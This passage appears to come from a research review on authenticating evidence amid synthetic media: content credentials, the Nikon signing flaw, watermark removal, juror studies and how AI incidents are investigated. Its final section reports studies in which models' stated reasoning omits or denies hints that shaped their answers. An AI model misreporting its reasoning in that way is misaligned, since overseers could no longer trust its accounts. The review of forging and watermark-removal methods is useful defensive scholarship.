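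The photographer then crops and brightens the picture in an editing program. The original hash no longer matches, so the program writes a second set of statements with a new hash, notes the two edits, refers back to the camera's record and signs everything with its own key. At trial, verification software checks both records. According to ImgKey's *How Content Credentials Work*, an explainer for developers, a successful check shows whether the chain is intact and whether the signers are trusted. The landowner should still bring the uncropped file, because a record of the crop doesn't show what the photographer cut off.

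Rule 902 requires a certificate from a qualified person, so the camera's certificate does not meet the requirement. That person could certify how the checking software works and what result it gave.

### Three ways to break the record

The easiest way to defeat Content Credentials is to remove them. They are stored in the file's metadata, which apps such as WhatsApp usually remove and anyone can delete deliberately, leaving a picture that looks like any other unsigned file. C2PA partly addresses this with a soft binding, which is either a watermark or a fingerprint calculated from the picture's appearance. Software can use it to look up the lost record in a database. ImgKey's *Hard Bindings vs Soft Bindings* describes these fingerprints as tolerant but fuzzy, and exact hashes as precise but fragile. A fuzzy match can find the right record, but an examiner then has to compare the pictures,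 because a fingerprint can still match after a small change, and that change may be the one in dispute.

A forger can also display a fake on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its images. Every entry in the record will be true, since that camera did take that picture at that time, so the signature alone cannot show whether the camera photographed a real scene or a screen. Some Sony cameras record depth, which would show that the subject was flat, and an examiner can look for the screen's pixel pattern.

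A more direct attack is to make the camera sign a picture it did not take. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign pictures under the C2PA standard. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure function, which merges several pictures into one. Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that he copied a file from a camera without C2PA onto the memory card, merged it with a black frame, and got a validly signed picture. He later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

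Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, but cameras whose owners had not reconnected them to the service could still sign pictures. The available checking tools also did not look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting. With that setting on, Horshack's pictures failed the check. An expert who reports a valid credential should therefore say whether the software checked for revocation.

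The revocation also affected honest photographers. Someone who used the camera to photograph a road accident on 1 September 2025 has a genuine picture whose credential Nikon has declared invalid. A trusted time stamp would not make the credential reliable, because the camera had the flaw from the day the software came out.

Nobody had stolen Nikon's key in 2025, but in 2011 a Russian company, ElcomSoft, extracted the key from an older Nikon authentication system and used it to sign doctored photographs, which Nikon's own software accepted. After such a theft, no cryptographic test can separate the thief's pictures from the camera's. If the thief got the key in June, a trusted time stamp from May shows that the picture existed before the theft, but a date from the camera's clock does not.

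### Watermarks in generated pictures

Content Credentials can also identify a picture as AI-generated, but they are as easy to strip from a generated picture as from a photograph. A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the picture itself. In Google's SynthID, one neural network makes many changes, too small for people to notice, to the pixels of a finished image, and a second network looks for the resulting pattern. By October 2025, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames.

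In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the watermark that Google offers to partners. They marked 10,000 photographs, altered them in 30 ways, and set the detector so that it would wrongly report a mark in about one in 1,000 unmarked pictures. The results below are for the most severe version of each alteration, with cropping classed as a spatial change and compression as a change in quality.

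| Type of alteration | SynthID | Meta's VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.97% | 52% | 15–16% |
| Quality | 99.99% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Several at once | 98% | 31% | 27–28% |

How well a watermark survives depends on whose watermark it is. The SynthID figures are impressive, but Google was testing its own product, and it tested ordinary alterations, not attempts to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible. In one known attack, a forger adds noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. In doing so, the model redraws the fine detail that held the watermark.

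A positive result is strong evidence that the picture passed through a tool that applies SynthID. It doesn't establish that the scene is invented, because someone may have used the tool to brighten a real photograph. A defendant photographed at a burglary could run the genuine photograph through an AI editor, then offer the marked copy as proof that the picture is fake. An unmarked copy whose hash police had recorded earlier would expose the deception.

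A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a forger can use a generator that adds no watermark. Many of the models that people can run on their own computers add none, and each company's detector looks for its own watermark. Suppose 30 per cent of the fakes that reach court come from tools that apply SynthID, and the detector finds 99 per cent of those. If a picture seemed equally likely to be fake or genuine before the test, a positive result raises the chance that AI produced or altered it to about 99.7 per cent, while a negative result lowers it only to about 41 per cent.

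### The labelling laws

Legislators in Europe and California now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. If companies comply, negative results should become more informative.

| Date | Law | What begins to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of new generative systems must mark output in machine-readable form, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it |
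| 2 August 2026 | California AI Transparency Act | Generators with over a million monthly users must add a hidden disclosure and offer a free detection tool |
| 30 September 2026 | California SB 1000 | The duties extend to generators of any size, with changes |
| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | The marking duty extends to systems already on the market before 2 August |
| 1 January 2027 | California AB 853 | Large online platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users |
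| 1 January 2028 | California AB 853 | Makers of new cameras and phones must offer an option to record a hidden disclosure |

The December date in Europe comes from an amending regulation, whose text the Council of the EU (2026) published in July. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that nobody has to go back and label content published before 2 August. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a voluntary code that the Commission has approved and that companies can follow to show compliance.

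The EU AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes will seldom apply to people who fabricate evidence, because the Act exempts anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity. That exemption probably covers a parent who clones a former partner's voice for a custody hearing, but the company that supplied the cloning tool must still mark the audio as AI-generated.

California changed its AI transparency law within weeks of the law taking effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold and the option of a visible label. It kept the hidden disclosure, which must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove, to the extent technically feasible. A litigant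 who finds one would learn far more than from a detector's score, including which company to subpoena.

SB 1000 exempts "minor modification", which could include some enhancement of evidence. A California State Assembly analysis, written before the bill passed, lists sharpening, scaling and removing background noise among the minor changes. The maker of an AI upscaler like the one in *Puloka* could argue that the program only sharpens and scales. A court might well reject that argument if the program adds a gun to the footage, but until a court does, an enhanced clip may carry no mark.

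None of these laws is a rule of evidence. An unmarked file remains admissible, and a judge should not assume that it is genuine just because it lacks the mark the law would require on a fake. Litigants also can't enforce the California act, since only public authorities can, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (August 2026).

### Files that have no record

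If signed recordings become normal, judges and jurors may start to distrust unsigned ones. The human-rights group WITNESS, which helps people film abuses, raised this concern in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019). The distrust would most harm people with old or second-hand phones and people in war zones, who may remove the time and place from a video because those details could get them killed. California's rule for cameras and phones will not help them soon, since it applies only to devices first produced for sale there from 2028.

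Distrusting a video because it lacks credentials would sometimes be reasonable. Suppose 90 per cent of genuine videos carry credentials, no fakes do, and a disputed video initially has a 10 per cent chance of being fake. If it has no credentials, the chance rises to about 53 per cent. But if the video is from a phone that cannot sign files, the chance stays at 10 per cent, because genuine videos from that phone never have credentials either. Judges can avoid much of the unfairness by asking what the particular device and app would normally have recorded, rather than what most files contain.

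The law does not currently require credentials, and a witness can still authenticate a video by describing what happened. Draft Rule 901(c) could weaken that protection. Brinsa reports that the facts its proposed note would treat as suspicious include missing metadata and a missing original. A video that a frightened witness forwarded on WhatsApp would usually lack both. The note should say that missing data is suspicious only when there is reason to expect the data to exist.

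Provenance software can also help people who don't own expensive cameras. The International Bar Association's eyeWitness to Atrocities app, launched in 2015, runs on ordinary Android phones, records a hash, time and location, and sends the footage to a secure server. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders in a case where prosecutors used photographs taken with the app. Users need a smartphone and must have installed the app before the event.

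Brinsa expects courts to rely increasingly on the record of how a file came to exist. His own objection is that this record usually belongs to someone, often a technology company, which decides how long to keep it. A fee or a closed account may also make the record inaccessible. Courts that rely on AI developers' logs depend on those companies in the same way.

Anyone can check a Content Credentials signature without the manufacturer's help, because the specification and the list of trusted authorities are public. Watermarks are harder to check independently. Only someone with access to Google's detector can look for SynthID, and although California requires a free checking tool, users have to trust its answer.

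American prosecutors can get the contents of an online account with a warrant, but most courts have held that the Stored Communications Act bars companies from giving them to a defendant who subpoenas them. The Act is less restrictive about upload times and other data about an account, so a defendant may be able to prove when a video reached a server even if they cannot obtain the video itself.

People can reduce this dependence by making their own record. Someone who films a police beating can compute the video's hash that evening with free software and email it to a lawyer. The email shows that the file existed in its current form before its owner could have known what the police reports would say, though it doesn't prove that the video is genuine.

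## How jurors, witnesses and judges respond to synthetic media

When a recording has no signature, watermark or known original, jurors may have to judge whether it is genuine mostly by what they see and hear. Psychologists have tested how well people can spot fakes this way. They have also tested whether altered pictures change what witnesses remember, whether animations sway mock jurors, and whether talk of deepfakes makes people doubt genuine recordings. Most of the experiments were short and online, and few closely resembled a trial.

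### Telling real from fake

*As good as chance* (Alexander Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people correctly told real from synthetic media 55.5 per cent of the time on average. The margin of error, about 49 to 62 per cent, includes the 50 per cent expected from chance, so they may have been guessing. Average accuracy was 62 per cent for audio, 57 for video and 53 for still images. For faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found 56.1 per cent accuracy across 36 studies.

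These averages include fakes from older tools. For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues used seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make clips of people speaking in public, then showed them to about 118 students. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) was closer to what courts do. It used the kinds of photographs people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and asked 136 people without forensic training to judge ten real and ten synthetic ones each. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) tested 87 people on short silent videos, and *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online listening game with 1,768 players.

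| Test | Material | Fakes caught | Genuine items recognised | Likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Five-second silent video | 53% | 76% | 2.2 |
| Tan and colleagues | Evidence photographs | 65% | 64% | 1.8 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent video, 8–12 seconds | 57% | 64% | 1.6 |
| Müller and Choong | English speech | 71% | 64% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio, as for software detectors, and shows that one person's impression is weak evidence. If a video has a 10 per cent chance of being fake and a typical viewer says it looks fake, the chance should rise only to about 18 per cent.

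Detection rates also vary widely between generators. The students in the *DF26* test caught 76.5 per cent of clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2 per cent of those that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, had built from the first frame of a real video. They also called 24 per cent of genuine clips fake, so they were essentially unable to tell the LTX 2.3 clips from real ones. Among the evidence photographs, people caught 93 per cent of the fakes from one generator and 48.5 per cent from another. A litigant who fabricates evidence can choose the tool, so the figures for the most convincing generators matter more than the averages.

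Confidence is only a partly reliable guide to accuracy. In the photograph test, people who were completely certain were right 82 per cent of the time. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 US adults on silent everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and on average their confidence about matched their accuracy. But those who rated their own AI literacy highly tended to be more overconfident. A juror who claims to know about AI may therefore have more influence in the jury room than their judgement deserves.

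Unlike these participants, a real juror can draw on the soundtrack, the witnesses, the lawyers' arguments and discussion with 11 other people. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) looks at a Reddit forum where people examine suspicious material together, and suggests that groups may detect AI-generated media that individuals miss. However, forum users can search the web for the original, which jurors are not allowed to do.

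Having more jurors improves accuracy by itself only if each juror does better than guessing. If 12 jurors each independently have a 65 per cent chance of being right, at least seven will be right about 79 per cent of the time. That falls to about 22 per cent if each juror's chance is 43 per cent, the accuracy on Veo 3 clips in the test by Sarfraz and colleagues. Real jurors influence each other, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how a good fake could fool a jury more reliably than it fools one person.

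Recognising a voice is also less reliable than courts tend to assume. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. The listeners were comparing strangers' voices, and a spouse or colleague might do better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about rulings such as *Burnley*, where a witness's familiarity with the defendant's voice was enough for the court to admit a disputed call.

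Training helps somewhat. Diel and colleagues found that people averaged 65 per cent accuracy in experiments that gave them feedback, AI support or other help. Players of the listening game, who learned the right answer after every clip, improved from 67 per cent in their first five rounds to 71 per cent after 15. But *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses without making their answers more accurate. A short lesson before trial would probably not make jurors useful detectors of fakes, particularly if it taught them the flaws of older generators.

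### What witnesses remember

An altered recording can also affect a trial indirectly, by changing the testimony of someone who was there. Kimberley Wade, Sarah Green and Robert Nash tested this in *Can Fabricated Evidence Induce False Eyewitness Testimony?* (2010). Sixty students each did a computerised gambling task beside another person. The researchers later falsely told the students that this person had cheated, and asked them to sign a witness statement only if they had seen it happen. Nearly 40 per cent of those who had watched a video doctored to show the cheating signed at the first request. About 10 per cent signed after hearing that such a video existed, and about 5 per cent after hearing only the accusation.

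Each group had about 20 people, so the exact rates are uncertain, and the researchers used ordinary editing rather than AI. But this is one of the most realistic experiments on synthetic evidence, because the students had been present at a real event and believed they were accusing a real person.

Some of them may have trusted the video without remembering any cheating. Other experiments suggest that false memories do form and can outlast a correction. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, researchers showed people doctored clips of themselves performing actions they had not performed, then told them the truth a few hours later. Belief in the actions dropped sharply, but many people still had mental images that felt like memories. A witness who learns that a video was fake may therefore be unable to recover an uncontaminated memory.

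In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI-edited images and AI-generated videos cause false memories. Their 200 participants looked at 24 photographs and then did an unrelated task. One group of 50 then saw the same photographs again, a second saw AI-edited versions, a third saw AI videos made from the originals, and a fourth saw AI videos made from the edited versions. When asked about the original photographs, the fourth group reported 2.05 times as many false memories as the first and was more confident in them. Edits to people produced the most false memories.

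The participants were remembering photographs, which are easy to confuse with later versions of them. A person who lived through a shooting has much more to remember, but often saw it under stress and from a bad angle. No experiment appears to have tested whether an AI-enhanced video changes an eyewitness's account of a live event. The judge in *Puloka* worried that it could, and the worry is reasonable given the existing studies. An easy precaution is to record what witnesses remember before showing them an enhanced or reconstructed version.

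### How far pictures persuade

In Saul Kassin and Meghan Dunn's classic experiment on computer animation (1997), mock jurors had to decide whether a man who died after going off a roof had fallen or jumped. The body lay 5 to 10 feet from the building in one version of the case, which pointed to a fall, and 20 to 25 feet away in the other, which pointed to a jump. The distance is good evidence. If the roof was 15 metres up, the drop took about 1.75 seconds, so a man who landed 7 metres (23 feet) out must have left the edge at running speed, about 4 metres per second.

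Jurors' decisions followed the physical evidence more closely when they saw a neutral animation that matched it than when they only heard testimony. When each side animated its own theory, more jurors reached conclusions that the physical evidence contradicted. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Animating justice?* reports that animation could have both "facilitative and prejudicial effects".

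In a more recent experiment, 238 undergraduates read a trial transcript and heard the defendant's account alone, with a still picture, or with an animation. The odds of acquittal were about five times as high with the animation, whether or not the account fitted the other evidence. If 30 per cent would have acquitted without the animation, for example, almost 70 per cent would acquit with it. The effect may well be smaller in a real trial, where the other side can call its own expert, than among students reading a transcript, but it would have to be much smaller before judges could ignore it.

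Both experiments support the test judges apply to illustrative aids, which is whether the picture fairly matches the evidence. They give less support to relying on jurors to deal with mismatches. Lawyers sometimes cite a claim, repeated in *Deepfakes in Court*, that jurors retain up to 85 per cent of what they learn visually and only about 10 per cent of what they hear. Even if that were right, it would not be an argument for animation, because a juror is worse off remembering a misleading animation than forgetting it.

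Most research on deepfakes and persuasion concerns politics. According to TechBuzz News (2026), researchers at Utah Valley University made deepfakes over a weekend on an old student laptop, tested them on 632 people, and found that they shifted opinion about as much as real videos did. The university's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026) reports that 58.7 per cent of viewers were convinced the synthetic videos were real, and that people who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes identified them no better than people who knew nothing about them. The size of the effect may not carry over to jurors, who, unlike viewers of a political clip, have a duty to weigh a video against other evidence.

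No mock-jury experiment on AI-enhanced video or on avatars of dead victims appears to have been published. For avatars, the best evidence is the reaction of one judge, Judge Lang, who praised the Pelkey video from the bench. Above the Law complains that there is "precious little study" of how video in general affects decisions in court.

### Doubting genuine recordings

Experiments on the liar's dividend have produced conflicting results about video. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was widely available.

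Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) returned to the question with genuine videos of two embarrassing incidents, and found that a politician who falsely called the footage a deepfake did benefit. However, they compared this claim with an apology, which admits the conduct, so almost any denial might do better. A defendant at trial has already pleaded not guilty, so the useful comparison would be between a deepfake claim and an ordinary denial. Nobody seems to have made that comparison with mock jurors, or tested whether a prosecution expert could undo the effect.

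People also doubt genuine photographs and recordings when nobody has claimed they are fake. In the photograph test by Tan and colleagues, participants rejected 36 per cent of the real pictures, including 51 per cent of the real receipts. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used excerpts from scam calls, often mistook human voices for artificial ones and did worse than chance overall.

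Müller and Choong think this distrust is growing. Players recognised 72.7 per cent of genuine clips in a similar game in 2021 but only 64.1 per cent in the new one, while the share of fakes they caught hardly changed. The drop has other possible explanations. Some of the new game's genuine clips came from collections that did not exist in 2021, and those clips may sound odder. The fakes had also improved, so a listener who still wanted to catch seven in ten would have to be more suspicious of every clip and would reject more genuine speech. In that case, the drop would reflect a reduced ability to tell real speech from fake as much as a change of attitude.

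Even police can mistake a real video for a fake. In 2021, prosecutors in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of a teenage cheerleader vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts later found no sign of manipulation.

Warnings could make such errors more common. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6 per cent picked out just the single fake, while the rest labelled at least one genuine video as fake. Two survey experiments with American voters also found that general warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos, without making them better at spotting fakes.

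A warning can help when there is a real difference to notice. In one experiment that *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews, people who knew that their partner in a text chat might be an AI identified it correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for people who did not know. But people can't question a recording as they can a chat partner. For recordings, a judge's general warning that "deepfakes exist" would probably harm honest parties more than it would harm forgers.

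### Labels, instructions and showing the original

Judges who admit doubtful images often rely on telling jurors what the images are. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky ran the closest test of this in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026). In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first read an explicit warning that it was fake. Most of those warned still relied on the video when they answered questions about the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning.

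Clark and Lewandowsky accept that the way they framed the task may explain part of this. Someone who watches a confession and is then asked about guilt may assume that the researcher wants an answer based on the video. Jurors would have other evidence to consider, but they also have to decide guilt after watching the exhibits, so the problem is not confined to the laboratory. The finding gives some support to the Arizona appeals court's view that no disclaimer could have cured the Pelkey video, although the study used an invented confession rather than an invented act of forgiveness.

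Later corrections may also fail to undo all the harm. In experiments on deepfakes of politicians that PsyPost describes, fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Media-literacy warnings had almost no effect. The harm mostly faded within a week, but jurors may start deliberating the same afternoon they see the footage.

Researchers have spent longer studying limiting instructions, in which a judge tells jurors to disregard an item or use it only for a certain purpose. Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence affected verdicts even when the judge told jurors to ignore it. Jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason. A judge who says "Ignore the added detail, because the software may have invented it" is therefore likely to have more effect than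 one who says only that the enhanced video is not evidence.

An instruction can also make jurors doubt reliable evidence. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* reports an experiment in which 335 mock jurors watched a filmed murder trial of about 35 minutes, with opening statements, cross-examination and closing arguments. The eyewitness evidence was either strong or weak, and jurors heard either a standard instruction or New Jersey's detailed one about the weaknesses of eyewitness memory. The detailed instruction made jurors discount strong and weak evidence alike, and the odds of conviction were about two and a half times as high under the standard one. The jurors did not deliberate, but the experiment was much closer to a trial than any deepfake experiment. It suggests that an instruction about deepfakes could easily make jurors discount genuine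 recordings too.

Wheatcroft (2017) tested a more specific warning on 60 people eligible for jury service in England, telling them not to give disproportionate weight to one piece of evidence. The warning affected their overall assessment of a witness when they had both a video and a transcript. The participants were split into six groups of about ten, so this result is a promising hint at most. An expert report from the University of Colorado Boulder recommends jury instructions and judicial training for video evidence, but there seems to be no experiment on whether either would improve decisions about synthetic media.

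Information that judges are legally required to ignore can still influence them. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski (2005) gave hypothetical cases to 265 judges, some of whom saw such information. The judges often failed to ignore it, for instance when it came from a privileged conversation between a lawyer and client, but succeeded in some other situations. The study did not involve video, and there appears to be no comparable experiment on deepfakes or avatars. Its results still weaken the usual presumption that judges can put improper material aside.

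Showing jurors the original beside the enhanced version may be a better remedy, because they can see the difference for themselves, but it may not remove bias entirely. The closest test concerns slow motion. Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse (2016) showed people surveillance footage of a real killing and clips of violent football tackles. Those who watched in slow motion thought the act more intentional than those who watched at normal speed, partly because the person seemed to have had more time to think. In further experiments with 2,737 people, showing both speeds reduced this bias but did not remove it.

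This bears on frame interpolation, which makes slow motion look smooth and natural. Side-by-side display may work less well for upscaled video. Jurors who see both speeds can tell what the slowing did, but they cannot tell from a blurred original whether the added detail is right. Researchers could test this by filming people holding guns and phones, enhancing the clips, and showing mock jurors the original, the enhanced version or both. The remedy would be working if jurors who saw both convicted less often when the software had invented a gun but not when the enhancement was accurate.

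## Evidence in investigations of AI incidents

When an AI system's conduct is in dispute, the main evidence is usually computer logs, and the company under investigation often holds most of them. Nobody can tell whether a log is complete just by reading it, whereas jurors can form at least a weak impression of a disputed video by watching it.

### What an investigator has to show

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to manage its orders, and then finds that a supplier's database has been deleted. To show that the agent deleted it, and why, an investigator needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions the shop had given it, what it read and wrote, and which commands it sent. The sender of an email may be to blame if the agent deleted the records because of instructions in that email, but the agent was not at fault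 if a shop employee typed the command.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording the inputs and outputs of the software around the model, such as filters, as well as the model's prompts, reasoning and actions. The business that deployed an agent and the provider of a tool it used can both log the same action. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), the business's log may show more about how the tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the provider's log may show more about what the tool did. In the example, the supplier's database log is especially valuable because the shop doesn't control it.

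| Record | Who usually holds it | How it is lost or faked |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Developer | The developer withdraws the model, or updates it under the same name |
| Standing instructions | Deploying business | Someone edits them and keeps no old copy |
| What the agent read | Deploying business, user, website owners | The user deletes a chat, or a web page changes |
| Outputs and reasoning | Developer or deploying business | Routine deletion, or an edited screenshot |
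| Tool actions | Deploying business and tool provider | An agent or intruder with enough access falsifies the record |
| Filters and other software | Developer or deploying business | Nobody logged them |

Chat screenshots are the simplest records of an AI incident and among the weakest. Anyone can use an ordinary browser to edit the text of a web page before capturing it. A genuine screenshot can also mislead, for instance if the user told the chatbot to repeat a threat word for word and then cropped out the request. Screenshots seldom show the model version, the company's hidden instructions or anything the chatbot remembered from earlier chats. Exporting the whole conversation is better, and comparing the export with the company's copy would reveal most editing by the user. If the company has deleted its copy, the screenshot may be the only record left.

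### Vehicle data

Crashes involving automated cars have given courts and regulators the most experience with such records. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Police released dashcam video in which she seems to come out of the dark just before the impact, and Tempe's police chief said the crash would have been difficult to avoid. But a dashcam can make a street look much darker than it does to a person, and the car also had radar and laser sensors, which work in the dark.

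The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found from the car's data that its sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour (19 metres per second), so she was over 100 metres away. A car braking hard on a dry road can stop from that speed in under 30 metres. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movement. The video showed none of this. Records from the streaming service Hulu, which had no stake in the case, showed that a television programme had been playing on the safety driver's phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

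The Cruise case shows how a company can mislead investigators even when the recording is genuine. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's staff played video of the incident in meetings with regulators but did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired later reported that internet problems had interrupted the video in some of those meetings, and that the staff had meant to rely on the video to show what had happened. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road-safety regulator. In 2024 it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

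In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), the parties disputed whether the crash data still existed. In 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. The family's lawyers wanted the data the car had recorded around the crash, but Tesla said it could not find the data. According to the Washington Post, the lawyers then hired a hacker, who recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer. The car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and deleted its own. Computers often delete a file only by marking its space as free, so the contents can survive. Tesla then found its copy, and its lawyer called the company's handling of the data clumsy but not deliberate.

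The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver 67 per cent. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The data let the jury compare what the car's software had detected with what the car did, but it did not settle who was to blame, because the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs got the data only because the car's computer had survived and they could pay an expert. Someone harmed by a chatbot has no equivalent device to search, because the model runs on the company's servers.

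### Chat logs and orders to preserve them

A growing number of lawsuits concern chatbot conversations that preceded a death or an attack. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes several, along with Florida's plan to subpoena OpenAI over a gunman's use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting. What plaintiffs can prove depends partly on whose phone or account they can open. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide quoted chats they had found on his phone. OpenAI replied that the excerpts needed more context and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

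The estate of a woman killed by her son sued in December 2025 and said that OpenAI had refused to provide the son's full chat history. Some of the conversations were known only because he had posted videos of himself scrolling through them, and he had chosen which ones to show.

Even a complete chat log proves only part of such a case. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists claims for defective design and failure to warn. The log can show what ChatGPT told the user, but a design claim also raises questions about what OpenAI knew and which alternatives it had tested, and the company holds those records.

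American law requires a party to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can remedy the harm if a party loses electronic records through carelessness. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the records were unfavourable, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. A company that is slow to stop deleting chats on a fixed schedule may therefore face only a mild penalty.

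In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. News organisations suing for copyright infringement had argued that users might be deleting chats that contained the organisations' articles. The order covered the conversations of millions of people uninvolved in the case, including many conversations they had asked OpenAI to delete, and OpenAI had to keep saving new ones until September. The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A sample that size is well suited to estimating how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, but in a case about a particular death it would probably not include the relevant conversation.

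### Rerunning the event

An investigator without a full log may try to repeat the event by giving the same model the same instructions. The result is a reconstruction, like an engineer's simulation of a crash. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word and usually picks among them at random, so the same instructions can produce different answers.

Turning off this random choice does not always make a model give the same answer again. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because of small rounding differences, which depended on how many other requests the server was handling. Such differences matter more for an agent, because each step affects the next. If each step has a 99 per cent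 chance of matching the original, a run of 200 steps has about a 13 per cent chance of matching throughout.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 per cent of runs, 100 reruns have about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of missing it. An investigator would need 299 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A company's report of 100 clean reruns is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't give dangerous answers, especially since at that rate 100,000 users asking the same question would get about 1,000 of them. But a plaintiff who gets the answer on the 300th attempt has shown only that the model can produce it, not that it did so on the day in question.

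These figures apply only if the investigator has the same model and context as in the original run. Developers withdraw old versions, and the original run may have depended on the date, a web page that has since changed, or something the chatbot had stored months earlier. Leaving out any of these may lower a 1 per cent rate to zero, or raise it.

Reruns are more useful for testing causes. Suppose the shop's agent deletes a test database in 40 of 100 reruns with the shop's full instructions, but in only one of 100 when the investigator removes the instruction to "clear out old records". This is strong evidence that the instruction makes deletion more likely, even if no rerun matches the original exactly. As with deepfake detectors, the other side should ask for the results of every rerun.

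### Asking the model why

Experiments confirm that a model's own explanation can be a poor guide to how it reached an answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced the calculations inside one of the company's models as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Nothing suggests the model was trying to deceive anyone. It had learned to explain addition from human writing and apparently learned to do addition separately.

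Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text reveals what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting one of the options. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), William Walden asked models directly about unusual content in the question. The models often denied relying on hints that the experiments showed they had used.

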